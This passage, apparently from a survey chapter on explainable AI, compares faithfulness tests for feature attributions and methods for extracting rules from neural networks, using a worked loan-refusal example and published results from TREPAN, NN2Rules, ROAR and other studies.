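Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions about the score. If I is a change subtracted from the input x, the attribution φ predicts that the score s will fall by φ·I. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

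INFD = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Lower infidelity is better, but the result depends on which changes are averaged. If the test removes one of the applicant's entries at a time, the gradients of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 predict every fall exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 are out by 2 for H and for U, which gives an infidelity of 2. If the test instead removes a set of entries chosen at random from all sixteen possible sets, the gradients are out by 4 whenever the set contains both H and U, and their infidelity rises to 4. The Shapley values are out by 2 whenever the set contains exactly one of them, and their infidelity is still 2. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, so a researcher's choice of changes can determine which method scores best.

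Other tests ignore the numbers and use only the set of features that an explanation highlights. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two of these in 2020 for classifiers of text. Shanklin and colleagues give their formulas for a highlighted set R:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the score should fall when its features go. It should have low sufficiency, because little of the score should be lost when only its features remain. (The name is confusing, since a set that is more nearly sufficient gets a lower number.) Here are the results for two possible explanations of the applicant's refusal, with 0 in place of every removed entry:

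| Highlighted entries | Points lost when they are removed (more is better) | Points lost when only they are kept (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| H and D | 7 | 6.5 |
| D and Q | 5.5 | 4 |

Comprehensiveness favours {H, D} and sufficiency favours {D, Q}. Removing H destroys the whole joint effect of H and U, but keeping H without U preserves none of it. DeYoung and colleagues used predicted probabilities instead of log-odds, but that would not change either ranking here.

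These tests resemble the contrastive and sufficient reasons described earlier, but they check far fewer cases. A proof of sufficiency covers every value of the free features, while the sufficiency test tries only one set of replacement values. This makes no difference on the loan classifier, because no entry lowers the score, so replacing the free features with zeros is the worst case. In a network where some features lower the score, a set of features could pass the test without guaranteeing the prediction.

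Deletion and insertion curves avoid choosing how many features to highlight. A deletion test removes the features in order of importance and records the score after each step. One way to summarise the curve, due to Wojciech Samek and colleagues, is the average fall over L steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)], for k from 0 to L

An insertion test starts from an empty input, restores the features in the same order and averages the scores. In this example, the Shapley order is D, Q, H, U, while removing the entry that lowers the score most at each step gives the order H, D, Q, U. The second order does better on deletion, with an average fall of 6 against 5.5, but the Shapley order does better on insertion, with an average score of −0.3 against −1.4.

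Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They construct a score with four yes-or-no features and three attributions for it, each of which comes first on a different test. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the tests can disagree even without features that raise the score in some cases and lower it in others.

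The tests also disagree on ordinary image classifiers. Kavak and Wachinger compared fifteen attribution methods on three collections of photographs and two types of network, using nine measures. The absolute value of the gradient had the worst deletion result, but on insertion it beat both methods that follow curved paths through a generative model. The measures mostly agreed on the best method, averaging over random-noise baselines, which came first on seven and second on the other two. But every removal test replaced the missing pixels with the average colour of the training images, and a different replacement might have produced a different winner.

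### What goes in the gap

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier. They repeated it with different replacements for the deleted pixels, including black pixels, average colours, blurred patches and random noise. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that they consider the test unreliable for comparing methods.

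They also prove that this can happen with a weighted sum of the inputs. If the test sets a pixel to zero, the score changes by the pixel's weight times its value. Integrated gradients and other methods that use both the weight and the value then give the best possible deletion order. If the test adds random noise to the pixel, the average change depends only on the weight, and the plain gradient is best. Each kind of method does best when the test removes features in the way the method assumes.

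Rankings based on insertion were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found an explanation that gives little reason to prefer it. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only the replacement, which is unlike anything in the training data, and about 80% of the final result came from steps where the image was still very unusual. Methods that quickly restore something familiar therefore do well whatever the replacement is, which keeps the rankings stable. The starting images were also not neutral, since for most replacements the network confidently assigned them to some class.

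Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information while keeping the image close to what the network has seen. None of the usual replacements did both. They propose generating an image that makes every value in the network's second-to-last layer zero, and report that it balances the two aims better. However, this replacement has to be computed separately for each network, so it cannot serve as a common standard for comparing explanations of different networks.

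In tabular data, some replacements produce impossible inputs. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect attacks in records of network traffic. These records follow strict rules. For instance, the average packet size cannot exceed the maximum, and some markers occur only in traffic that uses a particular protocol. LIME, SHAP and similar methods can break these rules when they alter a record.

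El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if two classifiers give the same outputs on all permitted records, an attribution method that uses only those records must give both classifiers the same attributions. A method that also uses artificial records outside the permitted set may give them different ones. A model can be built to detect these artificial records and classify them differently, and earlier researchers had done this to make both LIME and SHAP produce misleading attributions.

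They then compared ordinary attribution methods with versions that respect the rules, on four datasets and three kinds of classifier. In six of the twelve comparisons for LIME, the ordinary version picked the same top features on every run. In those six cases, the average overlap between runs of the rule-respecting version was only 0.575. The perfect repeatability had depended on how the program chose its samples. In five of the twelve comparisons, including all four with a neural network, the correlation between LIME's attributions and the effects of replacing features changed sign between the two versions. An analyst who used that correlation to decide whether to trust LIME would often have reached the opposite conclusion after switching versions. The rule-respecting version also changed the sampling, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

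The loan example has the same problem if every delinquent applicant also has recent inquiries. Keeping only H and D then describes an applicant with D but not Q, who cannot exist. If the test adds Q back, the score is 0.5 and the loss falls from 6.5 to 4. The two explanations now tie on sufficiency, and {H, D} still does better on comprehensiveness.

### Retraining after removal

A network's accuracy may fall after pixels are removed because those pixels were important, or because the altered images are too unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new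 network from scratch on the altered images. The new network can learn to ignore the replaced pixels. If its accuracy is still lower than the original network's, the removed pixels probably carried information that the remaining ones lack.

Hooker and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on collections of bird and food photographs. They trained five networks for each combination of attribution method and share of pixels removed. On ImageNet, replacing a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered this way still reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore happened because the altered images were unlike those the network had been trained on.

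The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit) all did worse than a random ranking, since removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced the new networks' performance less than removing pixels at random. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Two variants that compute gradients for several noisy copies of an image did much better than random. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

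These results are weaker evidence about the original network than they seem. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the network uses only one. A new network trained without that pixel can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy, so a method that correctly identified the pixel would look useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network and can miss redundant features until all of them are removed. They recommend testing several levels of removal.

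ROAR became a widely used benchmark, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and a related test called ROAD persistently favour blurry attributions. This may be partly because neighbouring pixels carry redundant information. A blurry map removes whole regions, while a speckled one leaves nearby pixels from which a new network can recover much of what is missing. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that the two methods that succeeded on ROAR appeared to remove whole objects.

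### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic requirement, that an attribution should change when the network does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new attributions with the originals. In a second check, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of those labels, then compared its attributions with those of a normally trained network.

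The attributions from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues note that they closely resemble the output of an edge detector. Plain gradients did change, as did the attributions from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the signs became unrelated to the originals almost at once. The integrated gradients formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the shape of the image appears in the attributions regardless of what the network has learned.

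Later work made the verdict on guided backpropagation less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. It used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to classify by one of them. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. When a picture has only one object, maps from very different networks may look alike simply because there is little else to highlight.

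Guided backpropagation still fails when the test compares two classes within one network. Kavak and Wachinger computed attributions for the correct class and for a random other class and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical. Guided backpropagation scored 0.98, while the best method scored 0.40. Guided backpropagation's attributions also had almost no correlation with the effects of removing pixels, which indicates poor faithfulness. Yet its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 84% of the images, so it would look plausible to anyone who judged it by whether it pointed at the object.

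Passing a sanity check is only weak evidence for using a method to debug a network, though failing one is good evidence against it. A program that reversed the sign of every correct attribution would be wrong about every feature, but it would still give different results for different weights.

### Data with known answers

If researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features carry information about the class and can check whether an attribution finds them. But they still have to decide what should count as the right answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show why this is difficult with an example in which

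X₁ = Y − X₂

Suppose a model has to predict Y from two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, which gives Y exactly. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2. With a baseline of zeros, Shapley values and integrated gradients give −2 to X₁ and 3 to X₂. X₂ gets the larger score even though, on its own, it doesn't help predict Y.

Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. A doctor who saw a high attribution for age might wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

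In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a two-feature problem of this kind and proved that most of the methods they studied assign importance to the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data. Removal tests do not expose the problem. Removing X₂ makes the model less accurate, and retraining cannot restore the accuracy because X₁ alone is noisy, so an attribution that assigns importance to X₂ appears faithful.

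Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Attributions that violate it are unsafe for many common uses, such as finding causes of disease or checking a model against expert knowledge. For example, a high attribution for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model uses sex to predict performance, or that it uses sex to correct another feature for a difference between men and women.

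The attributions are still true of the model, which does add X₂, and are wrong only as statements about Y. The property is therefore a good test for explanations meant to reveal something about the data, but the wrong test for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model depends on.

The same distinction casts doubt on an experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining. They created 16 features that all contained a shared source of noise, only four of which carried information about the class. The worst possible ranking, in their view, put the other twelve first. Without retraining, removing those twelve quickly reduced the model's accuracy, which made the bad ranking look good. With ROAR, accuracy did not fall until informative features were removed. But the twelve features were suppressors, which the original model used to cancel the shared noise, so the test without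 retraining correctly showed that this model depended on them. ROAR showed no loss because a retrained model could cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, which is a fact about the data rather than about the original model.

### Changing values inside a model

Researchers who can alter a network's internal values can compare attributions with measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. They trained simple classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers'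 scores. Then they raised each of 116 features, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

SHAP scores correlated with the size of the measured effect at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural one. Their correlations with its direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear classifier's raw weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. On the neural classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more closely than any of them did with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right, because methods built on similar assumptions can make the same errors.

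Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, the attributions identified the features whose values had changed fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52.

These results suggest that SHAP is a poor way to find what drives a language model, but they count less against it as an explanation of the classifiers. The attributions described how a classifier used the features, while the interventions measured how GPT-2 used them. If GPT-2 uses them differently, SHAP could be faithful to the classifier and still reveal little about the language model.

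### Stating what the explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many of these conflicts come from choices that the word "faithful" leaves open. They write faithfulness as

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)]

where e is the explanation. Each comparison ω sets the original input against another one. The assessment ℓ rates the model's response by what the explanation leads one to expect, and the aggregation A combines the ratings into one number. They rewrite eight existing tests in this form, including these:

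| Test | Inputs compared with the original | Response that counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered inputs | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The score falls more when the set has a larger total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the highlighted features | The score falls a lot | None needed |
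| Sufficiency | The highlighted features alone | The score stays high | None needed |
| Deletion curve | The input without its top k features, for each k | The score falls a lot | Average |
| Insertion curve | The top k features alone, for each k | The score is high | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they measure different quantities, not because one of them measures a shared quantity badly. Their reason is that the rewritten tests rank explanations exactly as the originals do and still measure different quantities. They also think the tests share one idea of faithfulness, since all of them judge an explanation by how the model's score behaves. The difference is that each test assumes the explanation makes a different claim about that behaviour. Requiring an explanation to be faithful is therefore incomplete until someone states what it claims. The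 explanation's purpose then has to justify the choice of test.

This account explains the loan example well. "The refusal depended on H and D" and "D and Q were enough to keep the score high" are different claims, so they need different tests. The argument that all the tests share one idea of faithfulness is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues include a test in their scheme only if it judges explanations by the scores of a fixed model, so the tests agree partly because of how they were selected. The scheme leaves out ROAR, which trains new models, and it cannot express the requirement that an explanation match the network's internal computation. Someone who insists on that requirement has a different idea of faithfulness, and choosing a comparison will not settle that disagreement.

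Haufe and colleagues want researchers to reverse the usual order of work by finding out what users need to know, formally defining a correct answer, and only then designing a method and testing it on data with known answers. Like Shanklin and colleagues, they expect different uses to need different definitions. The main difference is that Shanklin and colleagues require an explanation to match only the model's behaviour, whereas Haufe and colleagues think that most purposes also require facts about how the data arose. Each view seems right for different questions. The refused applicant is asking about the lender's model, so a suppressor in it would belong in her explanation. A medical researcher who hopes to learn about a disease needs Haufe and colleagues' stricter standard.

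Stating the claim can remove a conflict between tests. Suppose the applicant wants to know why the lender refused her and approved her neighbour, whose only entry is high card use. The comparison should then replace her entries with the neighbour's instead of with zeros, so U is present throughout. Removing H and D still lowers the score by 7 points, and removing D and Q still lowers it by 5.5. But keeping only her H and D now lowers it by 2.5, to 2, while keeping only D and Q lowers it by 4, so {H, D} does better on both tests.

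## Rules extracted from the network

The refused applicant and her neighbour each want one decision explained, but someone who wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general needs an explanation that covers every applicant. One option is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. Each path through a tree, from the first test to a class, is a rule. LIME also fits a simple model to the network, but only near one input, whereas rule extraction is meant to produce rules that hold for every input. If the rules are good enough, the lender could use them instead of the network.

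For the loan classifier, the three filters given earlier are already an exact set of rules: refuse anyone with D and Q, with H, U and D, or with H, U and Q. A shorter version refuses anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions "H and U", D and Q. Larger networks have too many possible inputs to list, and their exact rules may be too long to read.

### Querying the network, reading its weights, or both

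*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers. The first method appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Research then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did, but it has recently revived. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers. In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle proposed a classification that researchers still use. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit from the network's weights and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from the classes it assigns to chosen inputs. Eclectic methods mix the two.

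Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method from the mid-1990s. It grows a decision tree, starting with a single node that covers every input. It labels the training examples with the network's predictions instead of the true classes. Then it repeatedly adds a test at the node with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

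where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.

An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of examples as the tree grows, because each test divides them into smaller groups. TREPAN can make more by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests that lead to the node, and running the network on the result. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples for each choice of test. The program finds the best test on a single feature and then tries adding others. This can produce an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions. A branch ends when nearly all its inputs seem to get the same class. The tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

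If all sixteen loan applicants are equally likely, the best single tests are D and Q, which tie. Testing for "both D and Q" is better, and adding a third feature doesn't improve it further. The lender refuses all four applicants who have both, so that branch is finished. The other twelve go to a branch labelled "approve", which is correct for ten of them, so its priority for the next test is 12/16 × 2/12 = 0.125. With a size limit of one test, the tree would stop here, and the surrogate would be "refuse if D and Q".

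This rule agrees with the network on 14 of the 16 applicants, or 87.5%. The two exceptions are the applicants with H, U and only one of D and Q. The lender refuses them only because of the joint effect of H and U, which the rule leaves out.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four real datasets. The table compares its trees with the networks and with C4.5, a standard program that learned trees directly from the true classes.

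| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a kind of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees TREPAN extracted from neural networks were small and more accurate than those from C4.5, which needed 155 tests for protein-coding DNA. But for promoters, TREPAN's trees agreed with the true classes more often than with the network they were supposed to explain.

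*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) takes the decompositional approach and gets an exact result. Earlier decompositional methods assumed that each hidden unit is either on or off, but the output of a ReLU unit can be any positive number. NN2Rules therefore records a weighted sum of the inputs for each region in which a unit is active. For the loan classifier, it would start with the hidden unit, whose output is H + U − 1 when H and U are both present and 0 otherwise. It would then substitute each case into the score. If the applicant has both H and U, the score is 3D + 2.5Q − 1, which is positive if she has at least one of D and Q. If she lacks H or U, the score is 3D + 2.5Q − 5, which is positive only if she has both D and Q.

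To save computation, NN2Rules considers the features in a fixed order and cannot skip any. If the order is H, U, D, Q, the rule "D and Q" has to mention H and U first, so it breaks up into separate rules for the possible combinations of H and U. The three exact rules become five:

- H, U, D
- H, U, no D, Q
- H, no U, D, Q
- no H, U, D, Q
- no H, no U, D, Q

The problem is much worse for real data. Lal and Mithal trained a network with only nine hidden units to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. NN2Rules needed 12,802 rules to describe when the prediction was yes. Listing every combination of feature values that had a yes in the training data would have taken 1,793 rules, though that list would not cover new people. Keeping only the rules that matched someone in the training data reduced the number to 553, with a fidelity of 99.2%.

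*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) describes HERETIC, an eclectic method that learns a small decision tree for each unit. The network must be trained with a very steep activation function, so that each unit's output is close to 0 or 1. HERETIC then runs the training examples through the network, records each unit's inputs and outputs, and fits a tree to each record. Finally, it replaces every mention of a hidden unit with that unit's rules, until only input features remain, and simplifies the result. For the loan classifier, the hidden unit's tree would be "on if H and U", and the output unit's tree would refuse an applicant when at least two of D, Q and the hidden unit are on. Before the substitution, these trees show the developer that the hidden unit combines H with U. TREPAN cannot find this unit because it uses only the network's inputs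 and outputs.

### Four tests of a rule set

The 1995 classification included four measures of quality. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the rules give the true class, and fidelity is the share for which they give the network's class. Consistency is the share for which rules extracted after different training sessions all give the same class. Comprehensibility is how easily people can understand the rules. Researchers usually estimate it from the number of rules or conditions, although experiments are needed to test whether shorter rules help people.

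In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) trained networks to be easier for decision trees to imitate. One penalty pushed most weights towards zero, and another encouraged the units in a layer to respond to different features. For a network that predicted whether patients would return to hospital, the penalties raised the average fidelity of the extracted trees from 0.81 to 0.92.

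They also trained networks to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, using ten sets of random starting weights. With one setting of the penalties, the trees had an average fidelity of 1.00 but a consistency of only 0.52. Each tree matched its own network almost perfectly, so most of the disagreement between trees must have come from disagreement between the networks. That is a serious problem for someone who hopes to learn which mushrooms are poisonous, but not for someone using a tree to explain one particular network.

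Another of Schaaf and colleagues' mushroom trees tested only whether the mushroom had no odour. This tree would be very easy to follow, but they thought it revealed too little about the network to be useful. Having few conditions therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

Fidelity depends on which inputs are in the test. The rule "refuse if D and Q" scores 87.5% when each feature is present in half of the applicants, independently of the others. If each is present in only a tenth, the rule is wrong for 2 × 0.1³ × 0.9 of them, or 0.18%, and its fidelity rises to 99.8%. But "approve everyone" would score 98.8% on the same applicants, and "refuse if D and Q" still misses 15% of the refusals and is wrong for 18% of the applicants with both H and U.

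Two rules can also have the same fidelity and make opposite mistakes. "Refuse if at least two of D, Q and H are present" agrees with the network on 14 of the 16 applicants, just like "refuse if D and Q". It covers every refusal but also refuses two people the lender would approve, and it makes card use look irrelevant. Replacing H with U gives a third rule with the same fidelity, which makes credit history look irrelevant instead.

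Lal and Mithal measured fidelity separately for the test inputs that the network had classified wrongly. They used a simplified TREPAN that learned from the training examples without making extra queries. On a dataset about whether cars were acceptable to buyers, its fidelity was 95.1% on the whole test set but only 38.5% on the network's errors. The exact figures suggest that the network made only 13 errors, so the second percentage is imprecise, but fidelity also fell by a large amount for a tree trained on the true classes. When there are only two classes, a surrogate that disagrees with the network's wrong answer must be right. Someone who uses the surrogate to find out why the network made a mistake will therefore often find a rule that gives the correct answer and doesn't explain the mistake.

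### Rules found by evolution

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for rules by a process modelled on natural selection, starting with 100 rule sets. Each rule combines comparisons, such as "age above 60 and blood pressure above 140", and adds a weight to one class. The rule set predicts the class with the largest total, or a default class if no rule matches. The program scores each rule set by the share of examples on which its prediction matches the network's. It then makes new rule sets by combining the more successful ones and randomly changing thresholds, conditions or whole rules, and repeats this for 200 generations. A second version also rewards rule sets with fewer conditions. It keeps a rule set unless another is better on one of the two measures and at least as good on the other.

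Kodavanti and colleagues tested this on three medical datasets, which concerned breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on the patients whose measurements were in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range, and kept those with more extreme values for a separate test. Rewarding brevity had a dramatic effect on the number of conditions:

| Dataset | Middle 80%: before and after | Middle 90%: before and after | Middle 95%: before and after |
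|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 → 1.5 | 73.3 → 1.9 | 64.4 → 2.5 |
| Heart disease | 132.4 → 7.0 | 75.0 → 6.5 | 117.0 → 5.1 |
| Diabetes | 102.9 → 5.8 | 101.2 → 13.9 | 196.8 → 10.1 |

Accuracy barely fell, and sometimes improved. But in three of the nine comparisons, rules evolved directly from the true classes had fewer conditions than rules that imitated a network.

After learning from the middle 80%, the breast cancer network scored only 0.759 on patients with more extreme measurements, while the rules evolved without the reward for brevity scored 0.909. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture principles that hold beyond the training data.

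These scores must measure agreement with the true diagnoses, because if they measured agreement with the network, the network would score 1. The two accuracies differ by 0.15, so the network and the rules must disagree on at least 15% of these patients. With two classes, they disagree only when one is right and the other wrong, so the disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates, 0.091 + 0.241, or about 33%. The rules' fidelity on these patients was therefore between 67% and 85%. On ordinary patients from the same split, the network scored 1.000 and the rules 0.947, so the rules' fidelity was 94.7%.

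For the unusual patients, then, the rules classified better than the network but often failed to predict its output. A doctor who used them to predict how the network would classify such a patient would be wrong at least 15% of the time. The rules weren't always the better classifier, however. With the middle 95% as training data, the network scored 0.987 on the remaining breast cancer patients and the rules scored 0.933.

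Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules without the original data, by running the network on random values within each feature's range. These rules were usually less accurate on real patients. They attribute this to the rules learning to copy the network where it had little training data and was unreliable. If so, the rules may be less accurate but more faithful to the network across the whole range of possible inputs. The paper reports accuracy in both cases, which cannot show whether fidelity improved.

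### Rules about hidden units

A rule can also describe what happens inside the network. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that runs a network on many inputs and records the activation of each unit in one layer, either as a number or as on or off. The tool then fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these records. Every path that ends in a single class becomes a candidate rule, such as "if unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off, the digit is a 2". The tool tests each rule on new data and passes it to a verifier.

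Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* already described this kind of check on extracted rules in the 1990s, using linear programming to test whether a set of limits on the units' values is consistent. Prophecy first tries to prove a rule within a box bounded by the lowest and highest values that each input, and each unit in the layer, takes among the training examples that support the rule. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool fixes the layer's values to those of one example, and if necessary does the same with the inputs. Fixing the inputs always produces a proof, but only of what the network does for a single input, so the user can't judge how much a proof establishes without knowing which region it covers.

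For a network that reads handwritten digits, the tool took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covers 81% of the training images of that digit. The rule applies to a layer of ten units, apparently one for each digit. Unit 5 must be above about 2,203, and the other nine have upper limits, all but one of them below that value. The rule therefore nearly restates how the network picks the highest score. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer of 32 units, so it could reveal more about the computation, but it covered only 16% of the training images. After 20 minutes, the tool had ruled out six of the nine other digits, and the verifier had timed out on the remaining three.

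Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used the 263,168 values in one of its layers to look for rules that predict whether it will correctly tell a car from a truck. The paper gives one rule for correct answers and one for errors. Both were right about every training image they covered, but the rule for errors covered only 44% of CLIP's errors in the training set. On new images, the rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time and the rule for errors 36%. Judging by the published percentages, the test set had 100 correct and 49 incorrect answers, so predicting "correct" every time would also have been right 67% of the time. Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these rules, but with so many values and only a few hundred images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the training examples by chance.

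### Whether an approximate explanation can be a good one

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know when it is wrong cannot trust it or the network.

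NN2Rules is a partial exception to Rudin's argument, since its 12,802 rules are exact but few people would want them in place of the network. The rule set is also too long to be readable, so the argument still applies to surrogates that people can understand. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's similar argument, it is weaker against explanations that make only a small claim, such as "D and Q are enough for a refusal".

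A user who can run the network can check whether the surrogate gives the same class for a particular person, but the explanation can be wrong even when the classes match. For example, the lender refuses an applicant with H, U and D but not Q. The surrogate "at least two of D, Q and H" also gives a refusal, based on her delinquency and short history. She would conclude that paying down her cards is pointless, when it would lower her score from 2 to −2 and get her the loan.

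Rudin considers such mistakes more important than imperfect agreement. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race, a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar error in analysing COMPAS, a commercial tool used by American courts. ProPublica fitted a weighted sum that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

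Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates compute something different from the network and sometimes make different predictions, but he argues that they can still give significant understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules do not attract one another, and a model of how vampire bats came to share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. They can make a model simple enough to grasp, mark certain factors as unimportant, or remove real influences so that one pattern stands out. He argues that LIME's weighted sums do all three, and his defence extends to other surrogates.

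He also concedes that many current uses of these methods may not be well supported, partly because the methods often disagree with one another. He claims that nothing rules the methods out in principle, and that people should judge them as they judge scientific models, by their predictions and explanatory power.

Fleisher is right that a false simplification like the gas law can be useful, but as he notes, physicists know the conditions under which the gas law works. Users of most surrogates lack that knowledge, and they can't get it from an average fidelity of 87.5%. "Refuse if D and Q" becomes a much better explanation with the warning that it fails only for some applicants who have both H and U.

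Fleisher's standard also supports Rudin's objection to the rule about race. He thinks an explanation should convey causal patterns, meaning how changing one thing would change another. If race is not an input, changing it while leaving age and criminal history alone cannot change the prediction, so the rule fails this standard however well it imitates the model. A fidelity score would not reveal the failure. To detect it, someone has to change the features one at a time and in combination, and check whether the network responds as the rules imply.

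A lender can also replace a network with the rules extracted from it, whereas nobody can replace a gas with the ideal gas law. Craven and Shavlik's trees were between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks, which might be too much for a diagnosis but acceptable for a small loan. If the rules are accurate enough, using them to make the decisions removes the problem of fidelity to the network.

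## Whether people can use the explanation

A loan officer who works from rules that have replaced the network may still misapply them, or fail to notice when they give a foolish answer for an applicant. If opacity is relative to a person, as Zednik holds, only experiments with people can show whether an explanation removes it. Such experiments are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Smith and colleagues report that only 128 of the 18,254 papers they found on explainability and interpretability (0.7%) included a study with human participants.

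### Three levels of testing

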